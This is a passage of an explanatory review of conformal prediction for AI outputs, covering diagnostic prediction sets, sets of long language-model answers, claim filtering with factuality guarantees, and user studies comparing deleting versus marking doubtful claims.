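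The high share of single labels is less reassuring than it looks, because a set with both labels can't be wrong and every miss must therefore fall among the single labels. The team reports coverage of 78% and 82% in its two main analyses, which means five or six misses among 27 patients. If 24 patients had single labels, about 75% to 79% of those labels were right. Predicting that every patient would respond would have been right 67% of the time.

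*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that conformal prediction doesn't control the accuracy of one-label sets. For example, if a system with two possible labels had 80% coverage and gave a single label to half of its patients, 40% of those labels could be wrong. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) argues that the guarantee holds with any number of calibration cases but may be of little practical use when there are few, as is common in medicine.

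Another common measure is how often a set contains the right label when the model's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the model's errors. The paper calls these cases "rescued", but a patient benefits only if the doctor then finds the right label in the set or orders a test that identifies it. In the labelling trials, people often failed to pick the right label even when it was on the screen.

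Flagging a case may also affect how a doctor handles it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients without AI, with AI, and with AI whose unreliable predictions were hidden. Hiding them reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions. But knowing that the model has abstained gives clinicians information about the case, so they may not decide exactly as they would have without AI.

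### Why results from novices may not carry over

Experts may have less to gain from AI assistance. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, AI assistance raised junior residents' accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% and senior residents' from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, which could be due to chance. Similarly, the less experienced doctors in the cardiologist study benefited most from prediction sets. But the mammography study didn't use prediction sets, and its results don't rule out that consultants gained as much as junior residents.

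The kind of help may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on recognising skin disease in which AI explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently. The experiment did not test prediction sets, but its result is a reason not to assume that doctors respond to AI advice as online volunteers do.

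Doctors also have private information, such as a patient's history, so they may be better than volunteers at noticing when a set has left out the right answer. But a specialist who is confident in a wrong diagnosis might ignore a set that contains the right one.

Doctors must also consider that some mistakes do more harm than others, a factor left out of the labelling trials. If a set contains "negative" and "high-grade", a doctor may think "negative" is far more likely and still call the patient back.

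Unlike a volunteer, who has to guess, the doctor can also order another test. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, one patient's set listed three possibilities for a breast tumour: low levels of the protein HER2, none, or an unclear amount. The useful response was to order another laboratory test rather than choose among the three.

Suppose 100 women have sets containing both "negative" and "high-grade", and 10 of them have a high-grade abnormality. If the doctor's best guess is "negative" for all of them, a labelling trial would record 90% accuracy and no benefit from the sets. In a clinic, the same sets could lead to 100 follow-up tests that find all 10 abnormalities. If the sets often included "high-grade" without good reason, so that only one of the 100 women had an abnormality, the clinic would do 100 tests to find it. A labelling trial wouldn't count those extra tests either.

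## Can a reader use a set of several long answers?

The sets discussed so far have contained short labels, and a doctor can read a set like "negative, high-grade" at a glance. A language model's answer to a medical or legal question may be several paragraphs long. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people conformal sets of such answers. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people read several AI texts, mostly from older models, about the same question.

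### From sampled answers to a set

A classifier scores every possible label, but nobody can list every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore build a set by putting the same question to the model repeatedly. Each new answer has to pass two checks, and a third rule ends the process:

- The method discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low.
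- It discards an answer that is too similar to one already in the set.
- It stops when a score for the whole set is high enough, or when it reaches a fixed number of samples (20 in the team's tests).

The team sets the three thresholds using past questions with known good answers. With a 90% target, at least 90% of the sets should contain at least one acceptable answer. The team allows a 5% chance that an unlucky sample of past questions produces thresholds that miss the target. The guarantee doesn't identify which answer is acceptable, and all the others in the set may be wrong.

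"Acceptable" means passing a test that the designer chose in advance. A chest X-ray report passed if an automatic labeller gave it the same results on 14 labels as a radiologist's report. A news summary passed if its wording overlapped enough with a human summary. Such a summary could still contain a false sentence, so the stated percentage may be too optimistic for a reader who needs every sentence to be true.

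Quach and colleagues show how the number of answers needed depends on the model, using a simple case where each sampled answer independently has the same probability p of being acceptable. The probability that at least one of n answers is acceptable is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.4, it takes five answers to have at least a 90% chance of including an acceptable one.

Real samples aren't independent. A model that doesn't know a fact may get it wrong 20 times in a row, and drawing more samples won't help. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows that coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is right. If that share is 40%, no way of choosing among the samples can reach 90% coverage. In tests on 30 combinations of models and datasets, coverage averaged 65% overall and 74% on the questions that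 a classifier had picked out beforehand as likely to get at least one right answer. The method by Quach and colleagues returns no set when no thresholds pass calibration, which avoids a false guarantee of coverage.

### The cost of reading a set

The table shows the simple case above with p = 0.4, assuming that each answer has 250 words and the reader reads 240 words a minute.

| Answers in the set | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Time to read them all | Chance that a random pick is acceptable |
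|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 minutes | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.1 minutes | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 3.1 minutes | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 4.2 minutes | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 5.2 minutes | 40% |

Reading five two-word labels at the same speed would take about 2.5 seconds, so the five answers take 125 times as long. A reader who recognises an acceptable answer can stop there, after 2.4 minutes on average. A reader who can't tell good answers from bad ones spends four extra minutes and is no more likely to choose a good one. Someone choosing among labels also has to recognise the right one, but reading them takes very little time.

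Long answers are also harder to compare. Two diagnoses in a set are usually distinct options, but two long answers might agree on the diagnosis and differ on the dose, while a third has the right dose and the wrong diagnosis. With five answers, a reader has ten pairs to compare. A set may also contain every fact the reader needs even though no single answer is acceptable. The method counts that as a miss, although a careful reader could piece together a good answer from the parts, at the risk of combining the mistakes if they are careless.

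*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) displays ten GPT-4 answers to a puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers open by naming Keira. Two of those eight reach Clarissa after further reasoning, and another ends with the conclusion that nobody has an elder brother. The ten answers weren't a conformal set, but they would satisfy a guarantee of at least one acceptable answer, and a reader who went with the majority of the opening sentences would still be wrong.

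### How people handle conflicting texts

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three passages of up to 180 words, which the team generated with GPT-3.5 and edited. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

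When all the passages agreed, people nearly always believed them. Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from the passages, 54 switched, including 18 of the 19 who had been right. When one of the three passages disagreed with the other two, fewer people switched (38 of the 54 whose first answer differed from the majority's). But they switched to a wrong majority answer about as often (11 of 16) as to a right one (27 of 38). Disagreement made people more cautious, but in these small samples it didn't help them tell which passages to believe.

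People also rated the AI's ability lower when its passages conflicted. Lee and colleagues report that conflict also improved comprehension for people who read two passages, but not for those who read three. The evidence for this is weaker, because average comprehension scores were similar with and without conflict, and the gain appears only after adjusting for the share of correct passages and other factors. In this design, passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share that were correct. The experiment also used only one question.

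The fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the task of picking one text from a set. Eighty people, split into five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw no evidence, and another saw ten Wikipedia passages. A third saw a GPT-3.5 explanation whose verdict was right 78% of the time. A fourth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. The last group saw both the passages and the single explanation.

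| Evidence shown | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Showing both sides made people less likely to be misled by wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones. Weighted by how often the explanation was right, accuracy was about 69% with both sides, 74% with the single explanation and 73% with the passages. Based on the figures in the table, showing both sides would give higher overall accuracy only if the single explanation were right less than 60% of the time. Newer models are right more often than that on many tasks, although their mistakes may also be more convincing.

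People shown one text for a claim and one against it still chose wrongly about three times in ten, even though such a pair resembles a set that always contains the right answer. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in career wins. The supporting text repeated the false ranking as if it came from Wikipedia, and the refuting text correctly put him fifth. Both texts were fluent, and a reader without other information had little basis for choosing between them. People most often explained their choice by how convincing each side seemed.

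Participants must have skimmed the passages, probably with the help of highlighted keywords. Reading ten passages averaging 188 words would take nearly eight minutes at 240 words a minute, but participants spent 2.5 minutes on each claim, including the time to decide. Readers of a five-answer set would probably skim too, so they may spend less than the 5.2 minutes in the earlier example, but they could then miss a small difference that matters.

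Later studies haven't filled the gap. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, with short explanations written by GPT-4o. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced this over-reliance, and wide disagreement confused people. The advice was much shorter than a typical chatbot answer, and there was no guarantee that at least one adviser was right.

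*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a registered experiment with 308 people, found that participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that visible conflict makes people more sceptical, but participants saw only one answer at a time rather than a set.

### When the reader knows what is right

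A short set can work well as a question to the user. In an example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is more than one bowl. A language model proposes several next steps as multiple-choice options, and conformal prediction determines which ones stay in the set. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose. The method is designed to reach a chosen success rate, including tasks completed with the person's help, while asking as rarely as possible.

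This works because the options are a few words long and the person knows which bowl they meant. The chance of choosing correctly when the right answer is in the set (s in the earlier formula) is therefore close to 1. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so if they get a set of five explanations, they still have to work out which one to believe.

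A system could replace some long sets with a short question to the user. Azizi's example is a question about the capital of South Africa, which has three valid answers because the branches of government sit in different cities. Azizi's method generates several clarified versions of the question, then samples several answers to each. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the question is probably ambiguous, and the system could ask which branch the user means. If answers to the same version differ, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the system should look the fact up or decline to answer. Azizi cautions that the calibrated weight behind this diagnosis is informative only when it is stable across different splits of the data.

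Readers can also judge a set when they are choosing a draft to use rather than a factual answer to believe. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), 24 graduate students had three minutes to choose among nine AI rewrites of an email, and then edited their choice. All of them rated the final email above 5 on a 7-point scale of willingness to send it. An email is acceptable if the sender likes it, so the sender can check each candidate by reading it. A set of drafts could therefore be useful where a set of factual answers of the same length might not be.

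### Making long sets easier to read

One remedy is to highlight what the answers share and where they differ. Gero and colleagues compared a plain list with an interface that could show the answers in a grid and give similar sentences the same colour. The interface made no significant difference to how long people spent on the nine emails or how satisfied they were with the result, and some people found nine texts at once overwhelming.

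The interface was more useful in a harder task, where people had ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found more differences with it, but worked slightly longer (9.7 minutes against 8.8). The team counted the differences people listed and did not test whether they could tell which answers were true. One participant reported not finishing sentences whose colour marked them as similar to earlier ones. Skipping text this way saves time, but a reader could miss a change from "5 mg" to "50 mg", because two sentences that differ only in the dose would probably have the same colour.

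Another remedy is to group answers by meaning and show one from each group. If 14 of 20 samples recommend the same treatment, the reader needs to see that recommendation only once. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) builds the set from distinct answers and still guarantees that at least one is acceptable. But long texts in the same group can agree on the main point and differ in the details. Azizi's method, for example, groups answers by a numerical measure of similarity and shows the most common answer from each group. The guarantee is then about whether the set includes a group that matches the right answer, so it may not cover every detail of the text the reader sees.

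Removing repeats also hides how often the model gave each answer. Some participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues took agreement among ten answers as a sign of reliability. The study had only 19 participants and found no statistically significant effect on trust, so this describes how some people reasoned and is not a measured benefit. An interface could show the count beside each group, as in "14 of 20 answers agreed". Readers would still need a warning that the majority can be wrong, as it was about Keira.

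A system could also merge the answers into one text. Users of *LLMartini* (2025), a tool that combines the outputs of several models, reported less mental effort. But merging sometimes lost information, and some users went back to the originals to find it. The merged text is also a new answer that nobody calibrated, and it could combine a correct diagnosis from one answer with a wrong dose from another.

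| Change | Is at least one acceptable answer still guaranteed at the chosen rate? |
|---|---|
| Discard near-duplicates while building the set | Yes, if calibration includes this rule |
| Discard answers after calibration to shorten the set | No, because the discarded answer may be the acceptable one |
| Highlight differences, or show how often each answer occurred | Yes, because every answer stays in the set |
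| Show one answer per group | Only if calibration tests the answers that the reader will see |
| Merge or summarise the answers | No, unless the designer calibrates the new text separately |

None of the remedies that keep the guarantee helps the reader decide which answer is acceptable. Quach and colleagues partly address this by also selecting individual sentences that are likely to be correct. A separate guarantee limits how often this selection contains any wrong sentence. A reader could check the full answers against the selected sentences, but these may cover only part of what the reader asked.

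For many factual questions, a single answer with a controlled error rate may be more practical than a set of several. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) score each claim in an answer and multiply the scores. They draw an answer from those whose product passes a calibrated threshold, and the system can abstain. Ten claims that each score 0.98 have a product of about 0.82, so a long answer needs very high scores throughout. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method met its error targets and gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims did. The reader has only one answer to read, but may get none to the hardest questions, because the model seldom produces one that passes.

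## Is an answer still useful after doubtful claims are removed?

Another way to give the reader a single text is to delete the claims most likely to be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) calls its version of this claim filtering conformal factuality. The method splits an answer into single claims, scores each one and deletes those that fall below a calibrated threshold. With a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims.

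Deleting a detail from a text leaves more possibilities open, just as adding labels to a prediction set does. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows many more possible birthplaces than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky." But with the vaguer text, the reader doesn't have to look through a list.

### From claims to a filtered answer

Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write the answers, split them into claims and combine the claims that were kept into a new text. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained it. A claim that appears in more answers is more likely to be true, though a model can repeat a mistake.

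Suppose someone who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. The answer contains six claims, with invented scores.

| Claim | True? | Score | Kept at 0.85? | Kept at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is a painkiller | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Warfarin makes blood clot more slowly | Yes | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription | Yes | 0.90 | Yes | No |
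| Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding | Yes | 0.72 | No | No |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice | Yes | 0.60 | No | No |
| The risk disappears if the doses are two hours apart | No | 0.35 | No | No |

To set the threshold, someone checks every claim in, say, 99 past answers and records the highest score of any false claim in each one, or zero if every claim is true. As with prediction sets, the threshold for a 90% target is the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers, which might be 0.85. For a 95% target, it is the 95th smallest, which might be 0.95. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so it removes every false claim from a new answer if the highest-scored one is at or below the threshold.

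At 0.85, the reader learns what the two drugs are and where to buy one of them, but not that the combination is dangerous. At 0.95, the reader learns only that ibuprofen is a painkiller. All the remaining claims are true, but neither version includes the warning the reader needed.

A threshold of 0.5 would have removed the false claim and kept the other five. But nobody could pick that threshold for this answer without knowing which claims are true, and the threshold has to allow for other answers in which the model gave a false claim a high score. If the scores separated true claims from false ones better, the filter could provide the same guarantee while removing fewer true claims.

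The guarantee is also hard to meet because it covers the whole text, and small chances of error add up over a long answer. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims are true, but it let them keep few extra claims.

### How much survives

The first results were fairly encouraging. Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80% and kept around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar rise by removing only a tenth. The guarantee was loose in practice because there were so few calibration answers. The share of answers without a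 false claim had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits of the data.

Filtering can remove a caveat that the reader needs. In one of their biography examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist and an American football player, and noted that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered version is a two-sentence biography of the guitarist. A reader who wanted the football player would get accurate information about the wrong man, with no sign that the name was ambiguous.

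Medical answers lost more. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtering with the repeat-count score and a 90% target kept only 24% of the claims on average. They then trained a better score by combining four simpler ones, which raised the figure to 39% but still removed about three claims in five.

Cherian and colleagues' second remedy is to accept a lower probability that the answer is error-free. Their method sets this target separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. When the question was how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the targets ranged from about 50% to 85%. The method also calibrates these percentages, so among similar questions, answers labelled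 70% to 80% should be error-free 70% to 80% of the time. The reader gets a fuller answer and is told how reliable it is, but more than one in three answers labelled 63% would contain something false, and the label doesn't show which claims are false.

A single threshold can also be too strict for one topic and too lenient for another. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold on answers about inventions and landmarks together. The overall share of error-free answers met the target, but the share was above the target for inventions and below it for landmarks. Their method uses the wording of each question to predict how strict the filter needs to be, which brought both topics much closer to the target.

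Most of these experiments used older models. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less filtering. If at least 90 of the 99 past answers had contained no false claims, the threshold for a 90% target would be zero, and the reader would see nearly every answer in full, including the few with errors.

### Empty answers count as correct

If no claim passes the threshold, the filter returns an empty answer, which counts as a success because it contains no false claims. A system could therefore meet any target by returning only empty answers.

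Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often this happens. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Their "multi-hop" version searches up to three times, using what it finds to decide what to search for next. Before filtering, the retrieved documents and reference answers supported every claim in 56% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. After filtering, that percentage was close to the target overall, but many answers were empty.

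| Model and question collection | Non-empty answers, 90% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 61% | 22% | 8% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 67% | 32% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 51% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 52% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
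| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

The last column is the relevant one for someone who has received an answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, readers got an answer 10% of the time, and only 72% of those answers were fully supported, which is within the range for unfiltered answers. The guarantee allows this. If 90% of answers are empty and 5% of all answers, including empty ones, may contain an error, up to half of the answers people see could contain one.

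These figures probably make filtering look somewhat worse than it has to be. Each collection had only 60 questions, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With so few calibration answers, the standard formula for a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, so a single bad answer decides how much the filter deletes. If only a tenth of the 30 test answers are non-empty, the 72% is an average over groups of about three answers.

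The scoring was also crude. Rehman and Yeh scored a claim by how closely its wording resembled a relevant document, so a claim with the wrong date could still score highly. Only language models checked the claims, and they counted irrelevant claims as unsupported.

### Does the remainder answer the question?

A non-empty answer can still be useless, like the one about ibuprofen. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore use several measures of usefulness:

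- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers with enough correct information for someone to work out the answer to the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the same share, counting only questions where the unfiltered answer had enough correct information to begin with.

At a threshold of 0.85, the filtered ibuprofen answer is non-empty but not sufficient. The original answer contained the warning about bleeding, so under the third measure its loss counts as a failure of the filter rather than of the model that wrote the answer.

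Chen and colleagues gave the models reference material containing what they needed to answer each question, so an empty answer was a failure rather than a sensible refusal to guess. In tests on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, they found that filtering was of little use at high targets because so many answers were empty or uninformative. Bigger scoring models didn't reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation, but every method lost many true claims at high targets.

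The guarantee could also fail when the test answers differed from the calibration answers. When the team calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from another model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers raised the share again, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty.

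Sufficient correctness is closer to what a reader needs than a count of surviving claims, but a language model (GPT-5-nano) judged it. The measure shows whether the text contains the needed information, not whether a person would find, believe or act on it.

### When a later step needs a deleted one

Deleting a claim can also make the remaining claims harder to follow. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The first step works out the slope, the second writes the same slope in terms of an unknown, p, and the third begins "Setting these equal". Ordinary filtering removed the second step, which was true, and kept the third, so the reader sees only one of the two expressions being set equal.

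A stricter proposed standard, coherent factuality, requires each step to follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. The filter then considers only versions of the answer that include every step their remaining steps depend on. If step 3 depends on step 2, for example, the filter can keep step 3 only if it also keeps step 2. Calibration determines how many steps to keep.

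On mathematics problems, this method produced coherent, error-free answers 90% of the time and kept close to 80% of the claims. But an error-free answer can stop before the final result. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers included the correct final result, the same share as with ordinary filtering.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also report that their answers are more "legible", meaning easier to check. They tested this by having GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B grade each filtered answer as correct or erroneous, and the models made fewer mistakes with the coherent versions. People labeled whether the filtered arguments were coherent, but the team left tests of legibility with human readers to later work.

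A filtered argument may be more useful to a model than to a reader. When the team asked GPT to fill in the gaps in its own filtered answers, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent filtering at a 95% target, but only to 26% with ordinary filtering. The original guarantee doesn't cover the completed answers, because they contain new claims.

The method suits arguments better than other kinds of text. The graphs that models generated for biographies were nonsensical, because facts about a life don't follow from one another. The method also wouldn't necessarily keep a qualification in the answer. If an answer says that most adults can take a drug but people with kidney disease should not, the first claim doesn't depend on the second. A filter could delete the warning and leave only the first claim, which would still be true and coherent.

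### Marking the doubtful parts instead

A system could leave the whole answer on the screen and mark the parts it is unsure about. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. All were in the United States, nearly all had a degree and none worked in medicine. The model's answer was right for four of the questions and wrong for the other four. Everyone saw the same text, and the team randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

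- no information about uncertainty
- one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each (the "relation" level)
- the text with uncertain words shaded red (the "token" level)

People could also follow links in the answer or search the web. The table gives estimates from the team's statistical models.

| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
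|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation | 82% | 52% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token | 89% | 57% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without shading), which is the opposite of what a warning should do. This may be because the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them.

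The extra agreement didn't change accuracy because it was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, and the experiment had equal numbers of each. It would help with a better model. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people agreed at the rates in the table, their accuracy would be about 84% with shaded words and 79% without. This gain would come from trusting a good model more, not from spotting its mistakes.

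People who saw the diagram, by contrast, clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper's estimates of link clicks differ between analyses, but they are always lowest for the diagram. People who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI more, but they did not agree with it more often and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

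The experiment used the model's raw scores, which tend to be overconfident, so it did not test well-calibrated marks. The displays also differed in appearance as well as in detail, so a coloured diagram of words might have worked differently from coloured text. Some people found that the shaded words helped them see what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

Confidence marks are only as reliable as the scores behind them. *HoT* (2025) studies answers with highlighted supporting facts. In one of its tests, a language model rated its confidence in each highlight. It gave a high rating to 79% of the highlights in correct answers and 73% of those in incorrect ones. Low ratings were more informative, since they went to 6% of the highlights in correct answers and 14% of those in incorrect ones, but a reader would see mostly high-confidence marks in either case.

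### What readers think of filtered text

No published study appears to have tested whether people make better decisions with conformally filtered answers than with the originals. The closest experiment, *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), measured trust. It showed 148 people AI answers, including biographies, in five versions. One was the original, one highlighted the doubtful parts, and one highlighted the reliable parts. Another removed the doubtful parts, and the last made them vague, for example by changing "before moving to Paris in 1950" to "before moving to another country in the 1950s".

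When the doubtful parts were missing or vague, people trusted the AI more and rated the quality of the answers about as highly as that of the other versions. This suggests that readers don't mind losing some detail, at least when they don't know what it was, but it doesn't show that they were better informed.

The experiment also tested deletion under unusually easy conditions. Human annotators had already identified the false claims, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. A real filter deletes some true claims and misses some false ones, and readers' extra trust would extend to the errors that remain. Readers could also see where claims had been deleted, because "[..]" marked each gap. Do and Geyer chose this mark after interviewing six people, most of whom wanted to know that something was missing.

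Studies of marked text have also mostly measured opinions. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), people preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and found it easier to check than plain text. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that all six ways it tested of showing such scores raised trust. In *PaperTrail* (2026), by contrast, 26 people trusted the language model less with an interface that linked each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. Trust is therefore a poor measure of behaviour, and none of these studies can settle whether marking or deleting doubtful claims leads to better decisions.

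In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers with confidence labels, sources or neither. The labels and sources had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. These readings are very different for a filtered text, where a label of "90%" means that nine texts in ten are free of errors, not that nine sentences in ten are true.

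### The choice between deleting and marking

The best argument for deleting doubtful claims is that a false claim can't mislead someone who never sees it. Marking a claim as doubtful only works if the reader notices the mark, understands it and acts on it. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people agreed with more than half of the wrong answers whichever display they saw, even though they had a search box beside the text.

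But readers can't check a claim they never see. Someone who reads "Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding (uncertain)" has a reason to call a pharmacist. If that sentence is deleted and only three true, harmless sentences about the two drugs remain, the reader may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the combination is safe. Deletion also prevents readers from using what they already know. A pharmacist could confirm the bleeding risk at a glance, but only if the answer mentions it. In this respect, deleting doubtful claims resembles strict use of a prediction set, while marking them resembles lenient use.

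Whether it is better to delete doubtful claims or mark them depends on the stakes and on how often readers check. Suppose 100 doubtful claims each have a 72% chance of being true. Deleting them all removes about 72 true claims and 28 false ones, which is worthwhile only if believing a false claim does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. If the system marks the claims instead, and the reader catches half of the false ones and still believes all the true ones, 14 false claims get through. Deletion is then better than marking only if the harm is more than about five times the good. If marks also make readers reject true claims, the case for deletion is stronger. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

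A filter could avoid some of the damage by showing a notice when it removes a claim. For example, "The system removed a statement about taking these drugs together because it could not confirm it" adds no medical claim, so the guarantee about the medical content still holds, and the reader knows what to ask a pharmacist. Replacing the warning with a vaguer one ("Taking both may carry risks") would keep even more of its value, and a vaguer claim is more likely to be true. But the new wording would need its own score and have to be included in the calibration.

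The deleted claims could also sit behind a button, but that would help only readers who press it, and Warren and colleagues note that people often ignore links to sources. A useful trial would give people the same questions with the original answer, a marked one, a silently filtered one and a filtered one with a notice, then record what they decided and what they checked. It would need to include answers in which the filter had removed the one claim that mattered, because the four versions should differ most in those cases.
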